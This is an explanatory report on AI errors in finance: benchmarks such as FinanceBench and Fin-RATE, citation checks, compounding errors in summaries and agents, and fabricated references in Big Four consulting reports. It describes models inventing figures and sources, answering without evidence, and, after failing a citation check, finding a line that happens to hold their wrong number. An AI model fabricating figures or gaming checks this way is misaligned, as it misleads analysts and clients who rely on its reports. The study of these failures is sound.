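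Finally, the model or the software around it attaches a citation. Filings repeat the same numbers in many places, so a citation can easily point to the wrong place. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1-mini do 192 calculations on excerpts from financial reports and cite the location of each input. In 27 cases (14%), the result was right but the cited locations did not support it, even though the correct evidence was elsewhere in the excerpt. The count comes from an assistant's review, which nobody has fully confirmed independently.

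### FinanceBench: an early measurement

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of models that are given source documents. It has 10,231 questions about 40 companies, with answers and supporting text from 361 filings. Experts tested 16 combinations of model and set-up on 150 of the questions and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, either answered wrongly or refused to answer on 81% of these questions when it used a retrieval system.

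That headline rate combines refusals with wrong figures. An analyst who gets a refusal has to look up the figure, but one who gets a wrong figure may publish it.

When Islam and colleagues put nearly the whole filing into the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo answered 79% of questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Language models are a poor choice for answering financial questions, study says*. Its score rose from 19% to 79% although its ability to read a table had not changed, which suggests that most of the failures came from the search. The models are long out of date, but newer tests show the same contrast.

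### Fin-RATE: right passages and retrieved passages

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on harder questions in *Fin-RATE*. They split 2,472 SEC filings from 43 companies into 15,311 passages and built three tasks of 2,500 questions each. The first task requires finding details or doing calculations from a single passage. The second requires comparing companies, using 5.6 passages on average, and the third requires following one company over several years, using about three. A model wrote the questions and answers, two models screened them, and people checked those that remained.

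Three models then marked the answers as correct, partial, incorrect or failed. A correct answer had to be complete as well as accurate. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 17 models, first when they were given the right passages and then when the passages came from a search, using the best result from five search methods. The search scores are based on 500 questions per task.

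| Model | One passage, supplied | Companies, supplied | Years, supplied | One passage, searched | Companies, searched | Years, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
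| Average of all 17 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 | – | – | – |
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 | – | – | – |

Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, had the best score on single passages and almost the worst of these five on comparisons. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training on single documents, which teaches a model financial terms and typical numerical patterns but also makes it more likely to fill gaps with familiar-looking facts.

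(The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 18.60 points for questions about several years and 14.35 for comparisons between companies. The results table shows the opposite: comparisons had the larger drop.)

With the right passages supplied, GPT-5 gave an incorrect answer to 15% of single-passage questions, 29% of comparisons and 24% of questions about several years. Most of its other misses were partial answers, which left something out but contained no factual error. An analyst can tolerate a partial answer more easily than a false one, so the rates of incorrect answers are a better guide to the risk of fabricated figures than the low scores.

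When GPT-5 had to rely on the search, its rate of incorrect answers rose to 40%, 49% and 42% in the set-ups with the highest accuracy. It often answered even though the evidence was missing. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 also had web search when the right passages were supplied, and the search test left out questions that needed more than five passages.

GPT-5's scores are also less reliable because it was one of the three judges, and its vote carried 74% of the weight on the two tasks with several documents. Its verdicts on those tasks agreed with human ones about 90% of the time, but that figure covers answers from several models, so GPT-5 may still have scored its own answers too high.

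### Where the search failed

For questions that needed a single passage, the best search method put the right one in its top ten results only 45% of the time. For about 75% of comparison questions, the search found none of the needed passages. A model that has Norwick's margin but not Pellam Hardware's cannot compare them, however good it is at arithmetic.

Keyword search found evidence from the correct year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a vector index trained on financial text. The vector index was better at gathering passages from several companies, which describe similar things in different words, but succeeded in only 23.8% of cases. Many products combine the two methods. In Fin-RATE, the combination found fewer of the needed passages than keyword search alone on all three tasks, because the two methods' top results hardly overlapped and the merged ranking pushed good passages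 down.

Jiang and colleagues used freely available search components, and a firm that builds its own index for filings might do much better. The scores therefore show how badly a basic system can fail, but they are weak evidence of how the best commercial systems perform.

### What went wrong when the model wrote the answer

Fin-RATE sorts the errors that remain after retrieval into ten classes. Three of them (wrong unit or scale, wrong period and wrong calculation) also appear in Norwick's list. The table illustrates the other seven.

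| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Norwick has a higher margin than Pellam", when the passages don't give Pellam's margin |
| Contradiction | "Revenue rose by 20%. This decline reflects weak demand." |
| Excessive inference | "Revenue rose by 20%, so Norwick will soon need another factory." |
| Failure to combine evidence | The model uses both the original and the restated 2024 revenue without noticing the conflict |
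| Loss of precision | "Gross margin rose by 2%", when it rose by 2 percentage points |
| Misunderstood question | The analyst asks how revenue changed and gets a separate summary of each year |
| Misused context | The model overlooks the relevant passage in a long prompt |

Misreading the intent of the question was especially common in the task that followed a company over several years, where it accounted for 35% of the errors. In the comparison task, the judges found an invented attribute of a company, such as a policy it did not have, 22,885 times in 42,500 answers. That count is probably too high, because it includes errors that only one of the three judges reported.

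One model recalled two percentages from a company's filings, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, and swapped the years. In another case the model credited Cadiz with a competitor's improvement in cash, although Cadiz's cash position had worsened.

### Three meanings of a correct citation

A promise that "every answer comes with a source" can mean that the cited document exists, that it contains the number, or that the number answers the question. *Arabic Financial NLP* notes that an answer may cite a real page that supports only part of the claim or none of it.

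The existence of a cited document is the easiest of these to guarantee. A system that can cite only from its own index cannot invent a filing, as long as software checks the reference. A system that searches the web has to choose its sources, and a real source may be unofficial or out of date. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 AI agent set-ups on whether they used authoritative sources of the right date, which is a stricter test than whether the sources exist. GLM-5.3 scored 78.6% on this measure and Kimi-K3 scored 70.7%, although their overall scores were almost equal.

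Software can also easily check whether the document contains the number. A simple comparison of the quoted text and number with the cited location caught all 27 calculations with unsupported citations. CNN found a failure of this kind in Bing, and a similar check might have exposed it.

It is much harder to establish whether the number answers the question. One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks for Intel's cumulative share return relative to a technology index in 2010. Intel stood at 157 and the index at 191, which gives 0.82. The index also stood at 191 in 2011, so an answer that cites the 2011 column for the index reaches the right result with a figure from the wrong year.

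Nandula measured how often this gap matters. Ten small open models each answered 1,000 questions about 10-Ks and 10-Qs (quarterly reports), almost all filed in 2026. For each question, the models received three pages and had to cite a page number and an exact quotation. Software checked that the cited page was one of the three, that the quotation appeared on it, and that the quotation contained the figure in the answer.

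In the basic set-up, 6,237 answers to answerable questions passed all these checks, and 944 of them (15%) were wrong. The share ranged from 5% for Qwen3.5-9B to 32% for OLMo-3-7B. Of the wrong answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the correct line but the wrong period or column.

Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025 is a typical case. The relevant line contains four numbers: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The right answer is $3,145 million, but Qwen3.5-9B returned −2,874, apparently from the column for the same months of 2026. The answer passed because the page and quotation were correct.

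Telling a model which check it had failed and letting it try again did not reduce these errors for any of the ten models, and increased them for several. A model can pass on the second attempt by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong number. For all five models that offered extended reasoning, using it before answering reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number fell from 36 to 16 per 1,000.

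These models have between 7 and 21 billion parameters, and large commercial models probably misread columns less often. But whatever the model's size, a check that only confirms that a number is on the page will accept a number from the wrong column.

### What grounding gains

Despite these failures, a model with the right page is far more reliable than one working from memory. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 70B recalled 2017 revenue to within 10% for just over half of the companies. When given the pages, Qwen3.5-9B, a model about a seventh the size, answered 82.7% of Nandula's questions correctly with a valid quotation. The two tests used different questions and Qwen is a newer model, so the pages may not explain the whole difference. The best scores on FAITH, where models had the tables, also suggest that source documents help.

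Accuracy also depends on the kind of source. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked AI agents 500 questions about specific financial figures. Claude Opus answered 90.8% correctly when it could query a structured database and 19.8% when it had only web search. A structured database already labels each number with its company, period and unit, which removes several ways that retrieval from a filing can fail. Both researchers work for Daloopa, which sells this kind of financial data, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

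Giving a model the source documents can also lead it to decline when they don't contain the answer. The pages lacked the answer to 125 of Nandula's questions, and the ten models correctly replied "not found" between 78% and 100% of the time. GPT-5 seldom declined when given the incomplete passages in Fin-RATE. One likely reason for the difference is that Nandula's instructions offered "not found" as a valid answer. Another is that a passage about the right company in the wrong year looks more like an answer than a random page does. Even in Nandula's test, the models invented 73 figures that passed every check.

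The most dependable benefit is that a person can check the answer. Anyone with the page reference for the Bank of America figure can look at the column headings and see the mistake within a minute. A figure that a model recalls from memory comes with no page to check. The benefit depends on the reader checking the heading, the unit and any footnote, and people may assume they don't need to when they see a highlighted number on a genuine page.

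### Putting the whole filing in the prompt

Some systems now skip the search and give the model the entire document. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports that the filings in FinanceBench average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads). In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo could accept 128,000 tokens and Claude 2 could accept 100,000, so Islam and colleagues had to truncate the longest reports. Newer models can accept a complete 10-K. Tables then keep their headings, and the footnotes are always in the prompt, although the model can still miss them.

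Giving a model the whole filing has not made search unnecessary. In a test reported in *FinSAgent* (2026), a strong model received the full 10-K and answered 64 of 143 FinanceBench questions (44.8%) fully correctly. It averaged 2.98 for correctness, compared with 3.32 for a system that planned its searches. The team that designed the test also built that system. Stricter marking probably explains why the 44.8% is so far below the 79% from 2023, since a newer model is unlikely to have become so much worse at the same task.

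The length of a prompt can itself cause errors. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) summarises research in which models used the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle, although a later study did not always find this pattern. It also cites work in which 18 models did worse as prompts grew and as irrelevant material was added.

In Fin-RATE, the weaker models may have struggled with the amount of text as well as with comparing years or companies. The supplied text averaged about 800 words for single-passage questions, 36,000 for questions about several years and 44,000 for comparisons between companies.

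A long prompt is most practical when the answer lies in one report. Ten annual reports of average FinanceBench length would come to about 1.2 million tokens, and the model would have to process all of them for every question. The prompt would also contain both the original and restated figures for 2024, and the model would still have to choose between them.

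## How errors carry through multi-step analysis

Investment work usually takes more steps than looking up one figure, and firms now hand several of those steps to models in sequence. One model might summarise Norwick Tools' 10-K, and another might use that summary as its source when recommending whether to buy or sell the shares. If the summary gives Norwick's revenue as $512.7 million instead of $480 million and the recommendation repeats that figure, anyone who checks the recommendation only against the summary will miss the error because the two match.

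### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose an analysis has n steps, each correct with probability p, and the result is correct only if every step is. The probability of a correct result is then pⁿ.

| Chance that each step is right | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

At 95% accuracy per step, an analysis with 14 or more steps is more likely to fail than succeed. At 99%, the threshold is 69 steps.

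*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps fail independently and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Unequal steps are easy to handle by multiplying their separate probabilities (90% and 80% give 72%). Independence is a stronger assumption. It means that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another.

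In practice, errors at different steps are probably not independent. Suppose a model gets every step wrong on the 5% of filings with very confusing tables, and every step right on the rest. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but the whole 20-step analysis is also right 95% of the time, rather than the 36% the formula predicts. When errors cluster like this, more reports are free of errors than the formula predicts, but the bad reports contain more errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, describes a similar split between runs that go well and runs that fail badly. It treats the idea that errors compound independently as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed.

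A model makes more errors when its prompt already contains its own earlier mistakes, so errors can cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines this effect. Telling the model to check itself did not fully remove it. Showing the model only the most recent steps helped, but that works only when later steps don't depend on much earlier ones, so it doesn't suit a forecast, which always depends on its starting revenue figure.

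Peng and colleagues cite a software experiment in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from a correct starting point. A finance agent faces a similar problem when it works from a spreadsheet that already contains a wrong figure.

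A later step can also reveal an error in an earlier one. If a summary gives Norwick's operating income as $600 million, a model that divides it by revenue will get a margin of 125%, which should prompt it to go back to the filing.

Errors can grow in size as well as in number. One task in *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) is to calculate the growth in annual recurring revenue at Udemy's business division, starting from $527.2 million. The agent has to assume that the division will keep 97% of existing customers' spending and gain $25 million from new customers. The table also shows the result if an agent used a retention rate of 96% instead, perhaps taken from another group of customers.

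| Step, in millions of dollars | With 97% | With 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue kept from existing customers | 511.4 | 506.1 |
| Revenue including new customers | 536.4 | 531.1 |
| Increase over 527.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Growth | 1.74% | 0.74% |

An error of one percentage point in the input removes more than half of the growth, because the growth is a small difference between two large numbers. Analysts also calculate profit by subtracting one large number from another.

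### From a summary to a recommendation

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step chain on 300 MD&A sections from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. The documents came from the large US companies in the S&P 100 index and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. Four models, from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families, cut each document down to the 20 facts they rated as most material.

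A deciding model then read either a summary or the full text of the disclosure and used it to estimate the probability that the next quarter's return would be below −5% (bear), above +5% (bull) or in between (neutral). The researchers averaged three readings and took the most probable label as the model's view. The labels resemble sell, buy and hold, but the researchers' prompt instructed the model to ignore the share price and valuation, and described its output as "not a full investment recommendation".

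A model can give different answers about the same text because it generates them partly at random. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, an investment newsletter, reports that in the paper's first version, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made all the decisions, this happened about 11% of the time for MD&A sections and 9% for calls. When Gemini read summaries instead, its answer differed from the one it gave for the full text in between a quarter and a third of cases.

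The revised paper adds Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second deciding model and averages its results with Gemini's, which lowers the noise floor to 7.0% and 5.7%. If Gemini's rates stayed about the same, Haiku's decision changed on only about 3% of documents. The table gives the averages for GPT-5.4-mini's summaries and for three attempts to improve on them.

| What the deciding models read | View changed, MD&A | View changed, calls |
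|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's summary, with a prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| A merger of GPT-5.4-mini's and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| One of those two models' context summaries, chosen after checks against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary summaries changed the view on about 95 of the 300 MD&A sections, while rereading changed it on 21. For both kinds of document, summaries from all four models changed the view more than twice as often as rereading did.

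Changing the summarising model also changed the deciding model's view of the same document about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries made its views more bearish, and others' made them more bullish. A firm could therefore change some of its recommendations just by switching the model that writes its summaries.

### How a true summary changes the view

Norwick's operating income of $60 million includes the $12 million warehouse gain. A summary that reports the 50% rise in operating income and omits the gain contains no false statement, but a model given that summary may well produce a more optimistic analysis than if its input showed that income from selling tools rose by only 20%.

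Lee and colleagues found omissions of this sort. They used a model to split the MD&A sections into individual facts and label each one as a headline result, context that affects how to read a headline, or boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the full text but only 9% in the summaries. The researchers then added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the view. This restored the original view in 37% of the MD&A cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. The difference was smaller for calls, at 33% against 19–27%. Missing context therefore explains some of the changes, but adding it back did not restore the original view in most cases.

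Emphasis can have the same effect as omission. On a Lockheed Martin earnings call, management said it could not yet put a number on the opportunity from the Golden Dome missile defence programme, or rule out further problems on older programmes after taking charges on them. GPT-5.4-mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini's view was neutral after reading the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish after reading GPT-5.4-mini's. The GPT summary contains no invented figure, although a strict reader could say it overstates what management claimed.

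The study therefore does not count fabrications. Some of the summaries may also have contained false figures, but a change of view does not show how many. Klement attributes the noise floor to hallucination, which confuses inconsistency with fabrication. A model that calls the same filing neutral on one reading and bull on the next is inconsistent, but it may not have stated anything false.

A changed view is not necessarily a worse one. Lee and colleagues treat the full-text view as the standard and did not compare either view with human judgement or later share prices. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) argues that a model can read a disclosure in a long filing accurately and still fail to use it in its judgement, so a short summary might occasionally help. Some changes will also have been close calls, where a small shift in probability changed the label. But on MD&A sections, summaries moved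 the probabilities about three times as far as rereading did, so close calls are unlikely to explain all the changes.

The context prompt instructed the summarising model to keep the comparisons and caveats that give a number its meaning. It clearly reduced the changes on MD&A sections, but the improvement on calls was small enough to be chance. Checking two such summaries against the source and choosing between them produced the lowest rates in the table, though the advantage over the context prompt alone could also be chance. All the named models in the experiment were small and cheap, and larger models might lose less.

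### Agents that search filings and calculate

Finance agents follow a longer chain of steps: they search for filings, extract figures and calculate with them until they are ready to answer. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests them on work meant for a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. One question asks for the difference between Home Depot's and Lowe's days of inventory (roughly, how long each retailer's stock would last at its current rate of sales). The agent has to find two annual reports, extract inventory and cost of sales from each, calculate each retailer's days of inventory and subtract one from the other. It has six tools, including SEC filing search and a calculator, and a two-hour limit.

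The test has 927 questions, and the published scores come from 450 that Vals AI keeps private. Three models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", which cover facts or numbers without which the answer is useless. An answer that fails any of these scores zero.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on 29 October 2026, at 65.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. The best score in each category ranged from 84.8% for earnings analysis to 34.5% for financial modelling, which needs long chains of calculations. About half of the best model's answers passed every check (Vals AI reports both 50.88% and 55.79%). An answer also fails a check when it leaves something out, so the remaining answers were not all false. Vals AI has since replaced the test with version 2.1.

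In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) looked at what goes wrong inside such a chain. They ran the agent that Vals AI supplies with the test on the 27 public questions, using the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent often opened the filing for the wrong fiscal year, including in six of seven runs for Amazon. In one case it read the 2024 annual report although the 2025 report was in the same list of search results. It also confused gross with net interest, and a company's share value with its enterprise value (which includes debt). On a question about the aerospace company VSE, it divided by one segment's revenue instead of the whole company's in one run, and rounded 60.41 basis points to 60 in another.

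An early choice could make every later step wrong. On a question about Caesars Entertainment, the agent used a different starting figure in each of three runs. All three figures were 0.6% to 2.1% away from the expected value, more than the 0.5% the graders allowed, and the agent failed all eight checks every time. However, none of the figures it found reproduces the expected answer, so the failures may be partly due to an error in the answer key.

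The agent's results also varied between runs when nothing had changed. In seven runs on 18 of the questions, it passed between 105 and 123 of 149 checks. A firm that tries the agent once and sees it pass 123 checks could easily overestimate it.

Galeone and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts on the other nine questions and concluded that better instructions would fix 13 of them, better tools three and a better model four. This division is uncertain. Four other models, asked to classify the same failures, attributed them to the agent's model in 66 of 80 judgements. Extra instructions also raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points on the 18 questions they were based on, but by only 1.5 points on the nine new ones, which is within the normal variation between runs.

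Wang and colleagues, who work or used to work at the AI company Rogo, scored each step of an answer separately in their finance tasks, which helps to locate the weak steps. The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the available points, but all ten got the final answer right on fewer than 45% of the 928 tasks. These scores are low partly because the question writers kept only tasks that Rogo's own agent and at least one other leading system had failed. When an agent had found every input and chosen every definition correctly, most models scored about equally well on the calculations. The stronger agents did better mainly because they got all the inputs and definitions right more often.

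## Invented citations in reports by the Big Four firms

In 2025 and 2026, outside readers found false references in published reports from all the Big Four firms. Deloitte wrote two of these reports for governments, and EY, KPMG and PwC wrote the others to attract consulting clients. None of the reports was an audit of a company's accounts, but they matter for finance because analysts and advisers take market figures from such reports, and the same firms audit many of the world's largest companies.

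### How a model composes a reference

A model writes a reference the way it writes a revenue figure, by adding one likely piece of text after another. Deloitte's Australian report cited a book by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, which does not exist. Crawford has written a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, so "The Rule of Law and" is a likely start to a title after her name. The report was about welfare penalties, which makes "Administrative Justice" and "Welfare State" more likely to come next than "Australian Constitution". The Federation Press follows because it published her real book, and page numbers follow because legal footnotes usually end with them.

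This is a reconstruction, since the prompts are not public, but other references in the report mix real and false parts in the same way. The client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), checked them line by line. The examples below come from the file that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law.

| Reference in the report | Real parts | False parts |
|---|---|---|
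| Crawford's book on the welfare state | Author, publisher, first words of the title | The book |
| An article by Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice" | Author, journal, year, issue | The title |
| An article on the "now" economy by Michael Vasarhelyi and Miklos Alles | Surnames, first words of the title | The first names (swapped) and the rest of the title |
| A speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" in September 2014 | A Justice Perry, a Dr Natalie Cujes, and a forum that met that July and November | The speaker and the month |

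A hurried reader mostly checks whether a reference looks familiar, and each part of these invented references does. The invented title may even suit the sentence better than a real one would, because the model wrote it to fit. Exact page numbers make the references more convincing. Deloitte cited the book on the welfare state six times, with a different page range each time.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the Crawford book because its subject seemed to be outside Crawford's field. Newsday (2025) reported that Rudge concluded it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret".

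### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's 237-page final report is dated 4 July 2025.

Three days earlier, a DEWR official had emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues". Nine were broken links in the footnotes, six with a stray space and three that led to an error page. The list was probably not a missed warning about the invented citations. If the footnote numbers stayed the same, all three links that led to an error page belonged to real documents. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking the links would not have exposed them.

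On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked DEWR about four works. Two were books that Crawford confirmed she had not written, one was an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist, and the fourth was Carney's article under the wrong title. Deloitte drafted a press statement that day which included the sentence "The content of each article referenced is accurate." It wrote in a letter to DEWR that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only".

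On 27 August, five days after that assurance, the journalist wrote again about *Amato*, a Federal Court case on automated welfare debts. Deloitte's report quoted the judge, whose name it misspelled, on who bears the burden of proving a debt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The order contains neither the quoted words nor paragraphs with those numbers. In three places, the report gave the case number of an unrelated migration case. Rudge considered these errors worse than the invented books because they misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

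DEWR's own staff checked about 140 entries in the final report and marked roughly a third for review. Many of these had small faults, such as a wrong year. Others cited works that the staff could not find, including papers credited to the researchers Kieron O'Hara and Roger Brownsword. The manual checking was also inconsistent. The staff flagged the wrong number on one Ombudsman's report three times and accepted it twice. They also accepted a reference whose web address ended in repeated domain names, each followed by "+2", which looks like a chatbot's source labels pasted in by accident.

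The corrected report, published on 3 October, cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127 and removed the invented quotation. In it, Deloitte disclosed for the first time that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which DEWR had licensed and hosted. Deloitte did not blame the tool for the errors, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte Australia's chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

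Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. CFO Dive put the refund at more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract. DEWR's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

### Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page health staffing plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid just under C$1.6 million for it and published it in May 2025. In November, the local news outlet The Independent found that the plan cited research papers that did not exist (*Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*).

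Some of the invented papers listed real researchers as authors. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, with six others, only three of whom she had worked with. Another, supposedly published in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, is not in that journal's database. People who get a reference wrong rarely invent a new group of co-authors, so a language model is the more likely cause.

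A Deloitte spokesperson denied that AI had written the plan but acknowledged that the firm had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations, according to Paoli (2025), *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. Deloitte promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reports that the province asked the firm to check its work.

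### EY's report on loyalty fraud

In late 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty programmes such as airline points, under the names of two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, made the report the first subject of its investigation series, *Chasing the Hallucinations*.

GPTZero classed 16 of the 27 sources cited in an EY cybersecurity report as fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. They included supposed publications by Gartner, Forbes and McKinsey. EY removed the report in 2026 and said it was reviewing how it came to publish it. EY also said the report was not connected to any client work, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. That is true in a narrow sense, but International Accounting Bulletin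 reported that EY's consultants in Canada had used the report to promote cybersecurity services.

The report also gave inconsistent values for loyalty points. Its summary valued all the world's points at $200 billion and estimated that customers leave 30–50% of them unused, which would make the unused points worth $60–100 billion. On page 10, however, the report valued the unused points alone at $200 billion. Each valuation had a different false reference, one to Forbes and one to McKinsey.

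The authors also gave other figures different sources or periods on different pages. On page 6, they cited the payment company Paystone for a claim that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, but on page 11 they cited the fraud-prevention company Forter for the same claim. The figure seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. They also described an 89% rise in attacks as "since 2019" in one place and as from 2018 to 2019 in another. Forter's index exists and partly supports the second version, so the authors had a real figure but applied it to the wrong years.

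### How a false figure acquires a source

In second-hand fabrication, somebody publishes a false statistic, search engines index it, and people and chatbots then cite the publication. GPTZero found that EY's McKinsey reference came about this way.

| Stage | What appeared |
|---|---|
| A blog post on the website Financial IT | More than $200 billion of loyalty points lie idle each year, with a reference to a 2022 McKinsey report that does not exist |
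| EY's report, about six months later | The same sum for unused points, with the same non-existent McKinsey report in its list of sources |
| An article in the *Canberra Times* | A reference to EY's report, which more than 60 Australian newspapers carried |
| Answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | EY's report as a source on loyalty fraud |

The first two rows show an invented source moving from one document to another under the same title. The last two show only that EY's report reached newspapers and chatbots, not that the $200 billion figure did. GPTZero's sample question to the chatbots was about how long companies take to detect loyalty fraud.

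Each copy makes the figure harder to challenge. Suppose an analyst who covers airlines wants the value of unused points and finds EY's report. A citation to EY would pass the simplest checks, because the report was real and contained the number. The blog post would appear to confirm it, although both rely on the same nonexistent McKinsey report. Only someone who tried to open the McKinsey report would discover the problem. EY's withdrawal of its own report doesn't correct the newspapers, and later readers can no longer look up the reference there.

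Information Age's coverage of the scandal included a doubtful figure. It reported that more than 70% of the citations were AI-generated and either invented or wrong, but 16 out of 27 is 59%. The higher figure probably came from GPTZero's press release, which Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* quotes. The release described the report as "72% AI-generated", a figure that appears beside the count of citations but measures something else.

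### KPMG's case studies of AI agents

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. All 45 of the report's citations are for case studies of how companies in different countries use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero reported that only five of the citations pointed accurately to a real source. It found that another 28 had altered titles or other false details but could be matched to a probable source, and that the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

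That count measures how well KPMG wrote its references. GPTZero also judged whether each of the 33 traceable sources supported the claim it was cited for, and comparing the two sets of verdicts leads to a different conclusion than the count alone.

| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
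| Unsure, usually because only the title is wrong (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination, usually with a wrong title and a wrong author or date (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| All traceable references (33) | 12 | 7 | 14 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 "hallucinations" led to a source that fully supported theirs. A reader who checked only whether the references were correct would have trusted some of the wrong case studies. One of the two accurate references that did not support their claims seems to have been misplaced by mistake, because its footnote appeared two paragraphs too late.

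KPMG's report credits several companies with using AI agents, but the sources it cites don't support this. It says the railway company JR East uses AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruption, citing a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. For the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" in the source are human employees. The report also says the Austrian electricity company Verbund operates household AI agents, but the cited press release describes Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up with a different product. GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country and the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. That would explain the pattern well, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the tool and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

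UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed KPMG's descriptions of them in the case studies, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and the *Financial Times* verified GPTZero's findings. KPMG withdrew the report. Its spokesperson said the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", according to Going Concern.

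Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report by then. Some repeated its statement that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, a figure KPMG credited to its own research. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, reported 71% for what appears to be the same question. The 55% may come from another survey, and GPTZero accepts that the difference could have an innocent explanation.

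### PwC's four Middle East reports

In July 2026 GPTZero published its findings on four reports that PwC Middle East had issued since 2024, on public services, electric vehicles, AI agents and the security of vehicle charging. Only four of the reports' citations met GPTZero's definition of an AI fabrication. The clearest example is a citation of a paper on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. It names three authors and gives a volume and page numbers, but GPTZero found no trace of the paper in the journal or elsewhere.

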